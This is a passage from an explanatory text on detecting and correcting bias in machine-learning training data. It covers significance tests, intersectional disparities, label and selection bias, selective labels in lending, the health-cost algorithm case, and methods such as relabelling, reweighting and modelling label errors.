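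That makes sense for a university with a fixed number of places. It suits a lender less well, because approving one applicant need not mean rejecting another. Uniform Bias has the advantage of extending easily to many groups and to labels with more than two values. For two groups and a yes-or-no label, it often adds little to Žliobaitė's normalised difference. The two measures are equal whenever the number of positive labels is no larger than the comparison group, which is why both are 0.55 in the Adult data.

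### How much of the gap could be chance

Kamiran and Calders illustrate their measure with ten job applicants. Four of the five men got the job and two of the five women did, a gap of 40 points. With so few people, chance could easily produce a gap like this. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, which for rates r₁ and r₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people is

√[ r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ ].

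For the ten applicants the standard error is 28 points, so the test statistic is 40 / 28 = 1.4. By convention a gap is statistically significant if the statistic exceeds 1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when the true rates are equal. This gap is not significant. If the same rates came from 50 men and 50 women, the statistic would be 4.5, and chance would be a poor explanation for the gap. In the Adult data the statistic is about 45.

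Žliobaitė warns that a gap can be statistically significant in such tests but too small to matter. For example, with a million people in each group and rates near 24%, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be significant. She also warns that a gap that is not significant may still be real, because the sample may be too small to detect it.

A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of plausible gaps. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap. Suppose an auditor compares all the men in the Adult data with a small subgroup of women, such as those of one ethnicity in one age band, and finds that the subgroup has the same 10.9% rate as women overall.

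| Women in the subgroup | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 10,771 (all women) | 18.8 to 20.5 points |
| 1,000 | 17.6 to 21.7 points |
| 100 | 13.5 to 25.8 points |
| 20 | 5.9 to 33.3 points |

Even the last row understates the uncertainty, because the formula is unreliable for very small groups. Two high earners among 20 women is a rate of 10%. An exact calculation gives an interval of 1.2% to 31.7%, which includes the men's 30.6%, so the auditor could not rule out that women in this group are high earners as often as men.

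Checking many subgroups can turn up disparities that aren't real. If an auditor tests at the 5% significance level 100 subgroups that have no real disparity, about five will appear significant by chance. A gap found this way needs confirming on new data.

### Disparities that appear only in intersections

Small subgroups are still worth checking, because comparing labels separately by sex and by ethnicity can miss a disparity. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women, with positive-label rates of 60%, 40%, 40% and 60%. Men and women then have the same rate, 50%, and so do white and non-white people.

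Something similar happens in the COMPAS data. Scarone and colleagues analysed a version with 60,798 records, each with a low, medium or high risk score. High scores make up 11.2% of all records and 13.3% of those for non-white people, a rate 18% above the overall one. But the rate is 14.5% for non-white men and 8.4% for non-white women. An audit by race alone would suggest that non-white women receive too many high scores, even though their rate is a quarter below the overall one.

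In Adult, the disparity is larger when sex and race are considered together. *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) reports a Uniform Bias of 0.70 for non-white women in a fuller version of the dataset with 48,842 records. Scarone notes that the measure cannot yet show how much of this bias is specific to being a non-white woman and how much is the sum of the separate gaps for sex and race.

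### How many records a repair would need

Scarone and colleagues also calculate how many records a developer would have to add to remove the disparities, so that every group has the same mix of labels as the original dataset. For each group, the method keeps the count of the most over-represented label fixed and adds records with the other labels until the proportions match.

High scores are over-represented among non-white men in COMPAS. They have 4,510 of the 6,823 high scores, or 66.1%, so they should also have 66.1% of the original number of low and medium scores. This requires adding about 7,930 records with low scores and 1,110 with medium scores. Across all four combinations of sex and race, the repair adds 11,621 records.

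An exact repair would need 182,394 additions. Each group must contain a whole number of people, and the smallest groups that match the original proportions exactly are each as large as the entire dataset, so the four groups together would be four times its size. The extra precision would make very little difference. After the smaller repair, 11.223% of non-white men have high scores, compared with 11.222% of everyone in the original data.

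Calculating how many people to add to a dataset is easier than finding them. In the Adult data, matching the men's rate of high earners would take about 3,045 more high-earning women, but in Scarone and colleagues' example, a bank can find only 3,000. If the bank also adds 4,500 low-earning men, the men's rate falls and it needs only 2,077 high-earning women. Deleting records can also reduce the number of additions needed. For the fuller version of Adult, Scarone calculates that bringing every group's Uniform Bias within 5% of zero would take either 4,201 additions, or 1,599 additions and the deletion of 1,059 records of high-earning men.

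To test the effect of such repairs, Scarone and colleagues trained six kinds of model on repaired and unrepaired versions of three datasets. The repairs reduced accuracy slightly or not at all, and on COMPAS they improved every measure. However, the researchers scored each model on a held-out fifth of its own version of the dataset, so the test data differed between repaired and unrepaired versions. A model can score higher because the repaired data is easier to predict. Kamiran and Calders avoided this problem by testing on unmodified data, although its labels may be wrong too.

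### Who is missing from the data

A dataset can have equal rates across groups and still contain too few people from one of them to train a useful model. Scarone shows this with an algorithm that removes disparity while making the dataset as small as possible. It reduced a dataset of Taiwanese credit-card customers to as few as 24 people, and the accuracy of models trained on them fell sharply. He therefore sets a minimum number of records for every combination of group and label.

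An auditor should also compare the dataset with the population it is supposed to represent. Women make up only 33% of the records in the Adult dataset, far below their share of US adults. The mix of labels can also drift away from that of the population. Scarone simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model on the applicants it had approved. After ten rounds, defaulters made up 17.1% of the training data but 22.0% of the population. The lender could detect the problem by approving just 2–5% of the applicants it would otherwise reject.

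### When the sensitive attribute is missing

An auditor cannot make any of these comparisons if the dataset does not record the sensitive attribute. US employers may soon have less reason to collect it, because in July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers count their staff by sex and ethnicity. Žliobaitė argues that developers need the sensitive attribute during training even if the finished model does not use it, because without it a model could avoid discriminating only by luck.

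If only a few values are missing, an auditor can calculate the gap under the most and least favourable assumptions about those people's groups. If the whole column is missing, the best option is usually to ask a random sample of people to report their group voluntarily. A sample of 1,000 women would give a fairly narrow interval, as the table above shows, provided willingness to answer is unrelated to the outcome.

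The alternative is to infer the attribute from other information, such as names or occupations. The errors then distort the disparity. Let q₁ be the share of actual women among the people classified as women, and q₀ their share among those classified as men. If the errors are unrelated to income within each sex,

measured gap = (q₁ − q₀) × true gap.

If a model guesses sex correctly for 84% of the women and 84% of the men in the Adult data, then q₁ is 72%, q₀ is 9%, and the measured gap is 12.5 points instead of 19.6. An auditor who knows q₁ and q₀, perhaps from a survey, can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by q₁ − q₀.

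This correction fails if the errors depend on income, which is likely when a model infers sex from occupation or working hours. Suppose the model classifies half of the high-earning women as men and everyone else correctly. The measured gap rises to 26.6 points even though the model is right for 98% of people, so high accuracy alone does not make an inferred attribute safe to use in an audit.

### One gap, several explanations

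An audit cannot show what caused a gap, even with complete data and a narrow interval. Žliobaitė writes that a significant test result means discrimination is present, but she warns that raw gaps don't account for legitimate explanations, such as differences in education. She recommends comparing people with similar qualifications, as conditional parity does. That can narrow down the possible causes, but it doesn't check whether the labels are right.

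At least three situations could produce the Adult table. The records may be accurate, so that only 10.9% of the women earned more than $50,000. Or 30.6% of the women may have earned that much, the same share as men, but the data records 64% of those high earners as earning less. Or the labels may be correct and the same share of women as men in the population may earn more than $50,000, but high-earning women were only 28% as likely as other women to enter the dataset (1 divided by the odds ratio of 3.58). All four measures would be the same in each case. Adding records of high-earning women would bring the data closer to the truth only if such women were missing from it.

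## Finding out how the bias entered the data

The three possible explanations for the gap in the Adult data require different repairs, as a simpler example shows. Suppose a recruiter has files on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Its staff have marked 50% of group A and 30% of group B as qualified, and group A's labels are accurate. The same three kinds of explanation could account for group B's 30%.

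| History | True rate in group B | What happened | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | 50% | Staff marked 40% of the group's qualified applicants as unqualified | Correct about 200 labels |
| Selection bias | 50% | All of the group's unqualified people entered the data, but only 43% of its qualified people did | Find the missing people, or count each recorded positive 2.33 times |
| Real difference | 30% | The records are accurate | None; any constraint is a policy choice |

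In the selection history, group B has 700 qualified and 700 unqualified people looking for work. All of the unqualified people applied, but only 300 of the qualified ones did, perhaps because the others expected to be rejected. The files therefore contain 300 positives and 700 negatives.

The wrong repair can do harm. If the groups really differ, changing 200 labels marks 200 unqualified people as qualified. If the labels are wrong, giving the positives more weight raises group B's rate to 50% but leaves 200 qualified applicants marked as unqualified, and a model will learn from those errors. The recruiter needs evidence beyond the recorded rates to choose between the histories.

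### Rechecking a random sample of labels

The most direct evidence comes from relabelling some cases more carefully. Under label bias, 200 of group B's 700 recorded negatives are really positive, so experienced assessors who reread a random 200 of those 700 files should find about 57 errors. The assessors should find none if the groups really differ. Rereading even ten files would help the recruiter, because under label bias the chance of finding no errors among ten is only about 3%.

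With 57 errors in the sample, the recruiter can estimate that staff mislabelled between 160 and 240 of group B's applicants, which puts the group's true rate between 46% and 54%. If the sample had contained no errors, up to about 1.5% of the recorded negatives, or roughly 10 people, could still be wrong. In practice the assessors should also recheck group B's positives and both kinds of label in group A, because undeserved positives in group A can produce a gap too. The estimated error rate is useful even if nobody corrects the remaining files, because some training methods take it as an input.

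*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes audits of this kind at Facebook. In its example, labellers decide whether posts break a rule against bullying. An expert in the written policy judges a subset of the same posts, and the team treats the expert's decisions as correct.

The result depends on how accurate the expert assessors are. Assessors who share the staff's prejudice and notice only half of the errors would find about 28 instead of 57. Assessors who wrongly overturn 5% of correct labels would report 10 errors in a sample that has none. It helps to hide the original label and the applicant's group from the assessors, and to have two of them read each file so that the recruiter can measure how often they disagree.

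### Comparing the data with outside figures

A label audit cannot distinguish selection bias from a real difference, because the labels are correct in both cases. To tell them apart, the recruiter needs to know what proportion of group B as a whole is qualified, for example from a survey or a professional register.

| Evidence | Label bias | Selection bias | Real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among 200 rechecked negatives | About 57 | 0 | 0 |
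| Qualified share of group B in a reliable survey | 50% | 50% | 30% |

The two kinds of evidence also help when the bias has several causes. Suppose the assessors find 29 errors and the survey shows that half of the group is qualified. Correcting the labels would raise the number of qualified applicants from 300 to about 400 and leave about 600 unqualified ones. At a rate of 50%, there should also be about 600 qualified applicants, so a third of them are missing from the data. The recruiter would have to correct the labels first and then count each qualified applicant 1.5 times.

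Outside figures can mislead if they describe different people or contain the same bias. A survey of all adults in group B is weak evidence about those looking for this job. Arrest statistics are a poor check on a dataset built from arrests, because both leave out offenders who weren't arrested.

### Matched pairs

The recruiter could also test its staff with invented applications that are identical except for the name. If staff mark one version as qualified more often than the other, the name must be the reason. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, suggest a similar test for health professionals who recommend treatments online, using patient profiles with names common among different ethnic groups. They warn that few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. The recruiter's test also measures only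 how current staff behave, and the labels may come from their predecessors.

In situation testing, the auditor instead looks for matches inside the dataset. For an applicant from group B, the auditor finds the most similar applicants in each group and compares how many have a positive label. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) refines the method by learning the similarity measure from the data, so that an auditor can judge one person's treatment at a time.

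Situation testing can show where in the data a gap is concentrated, but not whether label bias, selection bias or a real difference between the groups caused it. Suppose some applicants have features that give them a 50% chance of being qualified, but only 30% of those in group B are recorded as qualified. Label bias or selection bias could produce that gap, and so could a real difference in something the files do not record, such as the quality of past work.

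### Measuring the standards of human labellers

Bakalar and colleagues advise against using an expert's rechecked labels to compare labellers' error rates across groups, because those rates depend on how many easy cases each group has. Labellers almost never mistake "Happy birthday!" for bullying, so a group that posts many birthday greetings will have a low false positive rate even if labellers treat its borderline posts harshly.

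They use signal detection theory instead, a model of human decisions that psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. It assumes that each post gives the labeller some amount of evidence that the post breaks the rule, and that the labeller flags the post if the evidence exceeds a threshold t. The evidence follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for acceptable posts and on d′ for violating ones. If FPR is the share of acceptable posts that labellers flag and FNR the share of violating posts they miss, then

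t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) and d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. With φ for the share of a group's posts that break the rule, a post exactly at the threshold has odds of

φ / (1 − φ) × exp(t × d′ − d′² / 2)

of being a violation. Bakalar and colleagues convert these odds to a probability, the implied threshold, and compare it across groups.

Suppose labellers flag 4.5% of acceptable posts and miss 38% of violating posts in both groups, which gives a t of about 1.7 and a d′ of about 2. If 20% of group A's posts and 10% of group B's posts break the rule, a borderline post has a 50% chance of being a violation in group A and a 31% chance in group B. Labellers therefore flag group B's posts at a lower probability of violation, even though the error rates are equal.

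That difference does not prove prejudice, because labellers who never see who wrote a post would produce the same figures if the two groups' posts were equally easy to judge. To pass the test, they would have to find out the author's group and demand more evidence against group B. The model also fails if many posts are truly ambiguous, because two normal curves cannot describe three kinds of post. If d′ is low for one group, it is difficult to tell whether that group's posts are hard to judge or the labellers are careless with them.

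### Causal diagrams and their assumptions

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. The three histories have different diagrams. Under label bias, an arrow runs from the group to the recorded label. Under selection bias, arrows run from both the group and the true label to whether a person enters the data. If the base rates differ, a causal path or a shared cause links the group to the true label. Drawing the diagram helps an auditor see what to measure next.

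Researchers usually cannot tell from the data alone which diagram is right. In Kusner and Loftus's diagram of visa decisions, the applicant's country, religion and occupation all affect the decision, and country also affects religion. Without further assumptions, data from this process could look identical to data from a process in which religion has no effect on the decision. Researchers need experiments or expert knowledge to choose between the two.

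Bakalar and colleagues are more sceptical, because the results of causal methods depend heavily on the diagram, which in most cases nobody can verify. Researchers can partly address this by varying the assumptions. Kusner and Loftus describe a trial in which unmeasured racism among jurors affects the verdict. A researcher can recalculate the effect of good legal representation under different levels of juror racism, including the worst plausible one, and see how much the estimate changes.

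### The health-care algorithm that predicted costs

An accurate label can still be a bad choice. The standard example is the US health-care algorithm mentioned earlier, which used spending as a proxy for medical need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines this commercial tool, which health systems use to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people a year.

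The researchers obtained the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The tool predicted each patient's costs for the coming year and did not use race as an input.

The tool looked neutral when judged against costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The researchers could also compare the patients' health, because they could link the scores to medical records. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

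The explanation is that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from barriers associated with poverty, such as transport and work commitments, and from the way the health system treats Black patients, including mistrust and doctors' biases. The cost figures were correct, so checking them against insurance claims would have found no errors.

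To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure overstates what a better model could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a model would have to predict.

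A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained new models in the same way on different labels and tested them on a held-out third of the data.

| | Model predicting total costs | Model predicting chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of the top 3% | 14.1% | 26.7% |
| Share of all costs that fall in the top 3% | 16.5% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the model became worse at finding expensive patients. Whether that is a loss depends on the programme's purpose. Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, because they are recorded only if a doctor diagnoses them. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, so some of their illnesses may be missing from the records.

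Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients predicted to have the most conditions at each score level.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* says that eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment when the study came out. Bakalar and colleagues reported in 2021 that the health-care provider was re-evaluating its prediction practices. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) uses the case to illustrate the question of whether a prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

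Later researchers have used the case to test ways of catching such errors earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) compares total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as candidate labels, and reports that a racially balanced sample of only 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased. The small sample makes the check practical, but someone must first propose a better label and collect it.

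*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the case to study which risk factors a model should use when its label is biased. The choice matters because some features predict the proxy better than the thing it stands for. For example, distance from a clinic may help predict spending but reveal little about illness. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) adds that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label, because it reliably measures how much care people use.

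### When only some outcomes exist

Selective labels are harder to check because the missing outcomes may never have occurred. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each group. It approves 900 from group A, of whom 810 repay, and 600 from group B, of whom 540 repay. Among approved applicants, 90% repay in both groups.

The lender can calculate bounds on each group's true repayment rate by assuming first that none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, and then that all of them would. Group A's rate lies between 81% and 91%, and group B's between 54% and 94%. Group B could therefore be a much worse risk than group A or a better one. These bounds hold however many of the rejected applicants would have repaid, but each group's range is as wide as the share of its applicants the lender rejected.

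Approving some rejected applicants at random narrows the range of possible repayment rates. If the lender approves 100 of group B's 400 rejected applicants at random and 60 repay, it can estimate that about 60% of all 400 would have repaid. Group B's overall rate is then about 78%, with a 95% interval of roughly 75% to 81%. The other 40 applicants default, which the lender would otherwise have avoided.

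Differences between reviewers can provide similar evidence without an experiment, provided applications are assigned to them at random. Suppose two underwriters each see 1,000 applicants. The strict one approves 500, of whom 475 repay, and the lenient one approves 800, of whom 712 repay. The lenient underwriter's 300 extra approvals include 237 extra repayers, so about 79% of the applicants they disagree on would repay, assuming the lenient underwriter would approve everyone the strict one approves. The remaining 200 applicants, whom both would reject, might all repay or all default, so the overall repayment rate could be anywhere from 71% to 91%.

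Lenders often use reject inference, predicting whether rejected applicants would have repaid based on the outcomes of approved applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) presents a version that relies on two assumptions. The recorded features must include everything that influenced both the lender's decision and repayment, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval. The first assumption fails if a loan officer rejected people after a worrying conversation that nobody wrote down.

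Coston and colleagues tested the approach on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded 44.9% of them. Since nobody knew whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, they simulated funding decisions and defaults for everyone, based on patterns in the real data. For every method, testing models only on funded applicants understated the disparity between disadvantaged areas and the rest. By filling in the missing outcomes, they found models with smaller disparities and similar accuracy. But the simulated decisions depended only on recorded features, so the experiment could not test whether real loan officers act on anything else.

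### Selective labels over time

The problem can grow when a lender keeps retraining its model on the applicants it approved, as in Scarone's simulation. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that a lender can badly misjudge its fairness by checking only the people it approved. Everyone in that sample was approved, so the approval rate among those who repay is 100% in both groups, and the measured gap in equal opportunity is always zero, however many good borrowers the lender turned away.

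Predicting the missing outcomes helps, but the errors in those predictions affect the groups unequally. Let r be a group's rejection rate and ε the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among its rejected applicants. Then

measured gap in repayment rates = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where 1 and 0 are the two groups. Suppose the predictions are 10 points too pessimistic for rejected applicants in both groups. If the lender rejects 10% of group A and 40% of group B, it underestimates group A's repayment rate by 1 point and group B's by 4. The gap between the groups then looks 3 points wider than it is, although the predictions were equally wrong for both.

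The paper proposes an algorithm that limits this error by sometimes approving applicants whose outcomes are uncertain. It tests the algorithm in a simulated lending market where borrowers' credit scores rise when they repay and fall when they default. A method that only maximised profit left a gap of 0.38 in equal opportunity. Three existing methods that measured fairness only on approved applicants did not clearly improve on this, with gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. The new algorithm reduced the gap to 0.05 or less, about the same as a method with access to every true label, but earned about 60% less than the profit-maximising method.

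The results were weaker in a simulation of school admissions, where no method got the gap below 0.12. The algorithm and its guarantee also depend on some of the approved people resembling the rejected ones. A lender can arrange that at some cost, but the authors acknowledge that learning through live decisions may be infeasible where the consequences are serious.

### What to conclude without clean evidence

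An organisation that can neither recheck its labels nor find reliable outside figures can still calculate how strong the bias would have to be to explain the gap. In the recruiter's data, if staff mislabelled a share m of group B's qualified applicants and made no other errors, the group's true rate is 30% / (1 − m). If they mislabelled 20%, the true rate is 37.5%. They would have to have mislabelled 40% for this bias to explain the whole gap. People who know how the staff worked may be able to judge whether 40% is believable.

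The recruiter can then train a model for each plausible amount of bias and compare the decisions. The exact amount matters little for decisions that stay the same, but the recruiter should report the range of results for those that change, since choosing one amount would hide the uncertainty. It may still impose statistical parity as a matter of policy, but it has no grounds to claim that this makes the model more accurate about who is qualified.

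Sometimes it is better not to build the model. Kusner and Loftus see a warning sign when ethnicity or another demographic characteristic influences nearly every variable in the causal diagram, because an algorithm would then hide the need for fundamental change in the system. In other cases the organisation can improve its future labels, and Bakalar and colleagues suggest reviewing the labellers' guidelines and how the labellers are selected.

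## Correcting labels by relabelling, reweighting or modelling the error

An organisation with good evidence that prejudice distorted its records may still be unable to recheck every label by hand. It can instead change some labels automatically, give some records more weight in training, or train the model in a way that allows for the errors. Kamiran and Calders' example of ten job applicants, with a 40-point gap between men and women, shows how these repairs differ.

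| Applicant | Ethnicity | Education | Job type | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Native | High school | Board | Accepted | 98% |
| Man | Native | High school | Board | Accepted | 98% |
| Man | Native | University | Board | Accepted | 89% |
| Man | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Accepted | 69% |
| Man | Non-native | University | Healthcare | Rejected | 30% |
| Woman | Native | High school | Board | Accepted | 93% |
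| Woman | Native | None | Healthcare | Accepted | 76% |
| Woman | Native | High school | Education | Rejected | 40% |
| Woman | Non-native | University | Education | Rejected | 2% |
| Woman | Non-native | University | Education | Rejected | 2% |

The score is the chance of acceptance that a simple classifier gives each person after learning from these ten records.

### Relabelling borderline cases

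Relabelling marks some rejected women as accepted and the same number of accepted men as rejected. With n₁ women, n₂ men and n people in total, each swap raises the women's rate by 1/n₁ and lowers the men's by 1/n₂. The gap therefore shrinks by 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, which equals n / (n₁ × n₂), and closing a gap g takes

M = g × n₁ × n₂ / n = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1 swap.

The method swaps the labels of the rejected woman with the highest score, 40%, and the accepted man with the lowest, 69%. Three of the five women and three of the five men now have a positive label. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on the changed data.

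Kamiran and Calders relabel borderline cases because changing those labels should reduce accuracy the least. They keep the number of acceptances fixed because a bank may have a limited number of loans, or a university a limited number of places. Making these choices also means assuming that the bias mostly affected borderline applicants, and that undeserved acceptances of men were as common as undeserved rejections of women.

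The second assumption fails for the recruiter discussed earlier if label bias explains the gap between 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Relabelling would swap 100 pairs and bring both groups to 40%. The swaps would correct at most 100 of the 200 errors in group B and create 100 new ones in group A. If all the original labels were right, the swaps would create 200 errors. Either way, the repaired data would have at least 200 wrong labels, even though it would satisfy statistical parity exactly.

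The scores are also biased, because the classifier learned from the same biased labels. In the table, a man scores 98% and a woman with the same ethnicity, education and job type scores 93%.

Closing one gap can also widen another. Before the swap, the employer accepted five of the six native applicants and one of the four non-native ones. Relabelling promotes a native woman and demotes a non-native man, so afterwards all six native applicants have a positive label and none of the non-native ones do. An auditor who checked only the gap between men and women would miss this.

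Changing labels doesn't always change the model much. Kamiran and Calders tested this with a classifier that predicts each person's label from the most similar people in the training data. Increasing the number of neighbours from 1 to 19 raised both accuracy and the remaining gap. A single changed label can decide a prediction when the classifier uses one neighbour, but it has less influence when the classifier uses 19. Developers therefore need to measure the gap in the model's predictions as well as in the repaired data.

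### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting changes how much each record counts in training but leaves the labels unchanged. Each combination of group and label gets a weight equal to the frequency it would have if group and label were independent, divided by its observed frequency. Half of the ten applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so under independence accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5.

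| Combination | Expected | Observed | Weight | People × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Accepted men | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

Both groups now have a weighted acceptance rate of 60%. The weights multiply a woman's odds of acceptance by 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25 and a man's by 0.75 / 2 = 0.375. If the scores in the table are accurate and the model can use sex, the woman at 40% rises to 60% and the man at 69% falls to 45%. Only these two people cross the 50% line, and they are the same two whose labels the relabelling method swaps. Kamiran and Calders prefer models that do not use sex when making predictions, and in such a model the weights can act only through features that differ between men and women, such as job type.

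Reweighting can undo selection bias in Favier and colleagues' model, because both multiply a group's odds by a constant. In effect, the method treats the data as if some accepted women were missing. The standard weights may still be the wrong size, because they too keep the overall rate fixed. If the recruiter's data are biased because qualified people from group B did not apply, both groups should end up at 50%, but these weights bring them to 40%.

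Reweighting can also make a model depend heavily on a few records. The one rejected man in the example counts as two people, so an error in his record has twice the effect. Developers can detect this dependence by checking whether the model's predictions change a lot when they remove a few heavily weighted records.

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, resampling gets a similar result by copying and deleting records until each combination reaches its expected size. Here, it adds one accepted woman and one rejected man, and removes one rejected woman and one accepted man. Uniform sampling chooses these records at random. Preferential sampling chooses the people closest to the borderline, so it copies the woman at 76% and the man at 30%, and deletes the woman at 40% and the man at 69%. Copying records adds no new information, unlike adding new people to reduce Uniform Bias.

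On US census income data, preferential sampling reduced the gap in a decision tree's predictions from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Relabelling and preferential sampling generally gave the best combinations of accuracy and parity, and reweighting and uniform sampling did somewhat worse. Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy against the recorded labels throughout.

### Deriving weights from a theory of the bias

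Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derive weights by assuming that the true labels satisfy the chosen constraint and that the people who recorded the labels tried to be accurate but were biased to some degree. Under these assumptions, the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as that amount of bias allows.

To measure closeness they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Let p(y | x) be the true probability of label y for a person with features x, and q(y | x) the recorded one. For each x, the problem is to minimise

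Σ q(y | x) × [log q(y | x) − log p(y | x) + λ × c(x, y)],

where the sum runs over the two labels. The function c expresses the constraint. For statistical parity, its average across everyone is the group's positive rate minus the overall rate. The number λ reflects how strong the bias is. At the minimum, log q equals log p − λc plus a constant, so

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(−λ × c(x, y)).

Reversing the sign of the exponent recovers the true probabilities from the recorded ones. For statistical parity, this again means multiplying each group's odds by a constant, as Kamiran and Calders's weights do. The difference lies in how the two methods find that constant. Kamiran and Calders calculate it once from the counts in the data, while Jiang and Nachum adjust it until the model's predictions satisfy the constraint:

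1. Set λ to 0 for every group and train a model with equal weights.
2. Subtract the overall rate of positive predictions from each group's rate.
3. Lower λ for groups above the overall rate and raise it for groups below it.
4. Give each positive record in a group the weight e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and each negative record 1 / (1 + e^λ).
5. Retrain the model and return to step 2.

In the ten-applicant example, the first model accepts 40% of women and 80% of men, compared with 60% overall. With the step size that Jiang and Nachum use, λ becomes 0.2 for women and −0.2 for men. If each retrained model only multiplies the odds behind the scores in the table, the woman who scored 40% rises above 50% in the third round and the man who scored 69% falls below 50% in the sixth. The updates then stop, with three women and three men accepted.

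Jiang and Nachum prove that a model trained with the right weights approaches the true label probabilities as the data grows. The proof assumes that the theory of the bias is correct, that similar people have similar probabilities, that the model is flexible enough, and that the values of λ are correct. It does not show that the procedure above finds those values. The guaranteed convergence is also slow. With n training examples and D features, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4 + 2D)), so halving the bound with ten features takes about 17 million times as much data. The bound is better if the features are closely related.

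The method's most doubtful assumption is that the true labels satisfy the constraint. If the groups' true base rates differ, enforcing parity treats the real difference as bias. The method is also difficult to use with equal opportunity and equalized odds because they depend on the true labels, so in practice they are checked against the recorded labels.

On the US communities and crime data, the method reduced the parity violation from 0.42 to 0.01, but the share of wrong predictions rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. The increase in errors could mean that many recorded labels were wrong or that the repair damaged the model, and it is impossible to tell which from the recorded labels.

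Jiang and Nachum therefore ran another test in which they knew the true labels. In a standard set of handwritten digit images, they changed the label of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A model trained on the damaged labels identified 88.2% of test images correctly. Their method raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels, and a more conventional way of enforcing the constraint reached 94.1%. The result is encouraging because the method helped even though random relabelling does not quite match their theory. But they gave the method the correct proportion of 2s, 10%, and an employer rarely knows the equivalent figure for its applicants.

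### Training through a model of the errors

Multiplying the odds cannot describe every kind of label bias. Suppose staff reject 40% of a group's qualified applicants at random. An applicant who is certainly qualified then has a 60% chance of a positive recorded label, and no finite weight turns 60% into 100%. A suitable weight can still produce the right yes-or-no decisions in some such cases, but the probabilities will be wrong.

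ProbLog4Fairness, the method of Adriaensen and colleagues, lets developers write down the errors directly. ProbLog is a programming language for logical rules that hold with a given probability. A developer might write, for instance, that a qualified applicant from one group is rejected with probability u, and that an unqualified one is accepted with probability v. A neural network estimates the chance h(x) that the true label is positive, and the rules convert it into the chance of a positive recorded label, with the same formula that Favier and colleagues use for label bias:

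P(Ỹ = 1 | x) = (1 − u) × h(x) + v × (1 − h(x)).

Training adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch between this converted figure and the recorded label. The network therefore learns to predict the true label without ever being given one. After training, the developer drops the rules and uses h(x) alone.

When features are inaccurate, the rules are still used after training, because future applicants' features will contain the same errors. The rules list the possible true values of a feature, and the final prediction is the average of the predictions for those values, weighted by how likely each value is.

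The method does not require equal base rates or a fixed number of positive labels. In simulations with a real difference between the groups, it removed only the added bias, while relabelling and a method that enforces parity on the finished model also removed the real difference.

It does require the error rates. A network cannot learn u and h(x) together from biased labels, because many combinations fit equally well. Suppose people with certain features have a 40% chance of a positive recorded label, and that v is zero. All of these explanations fit:

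| Share of qualified people rejected (u) | True chance of being qualified |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |

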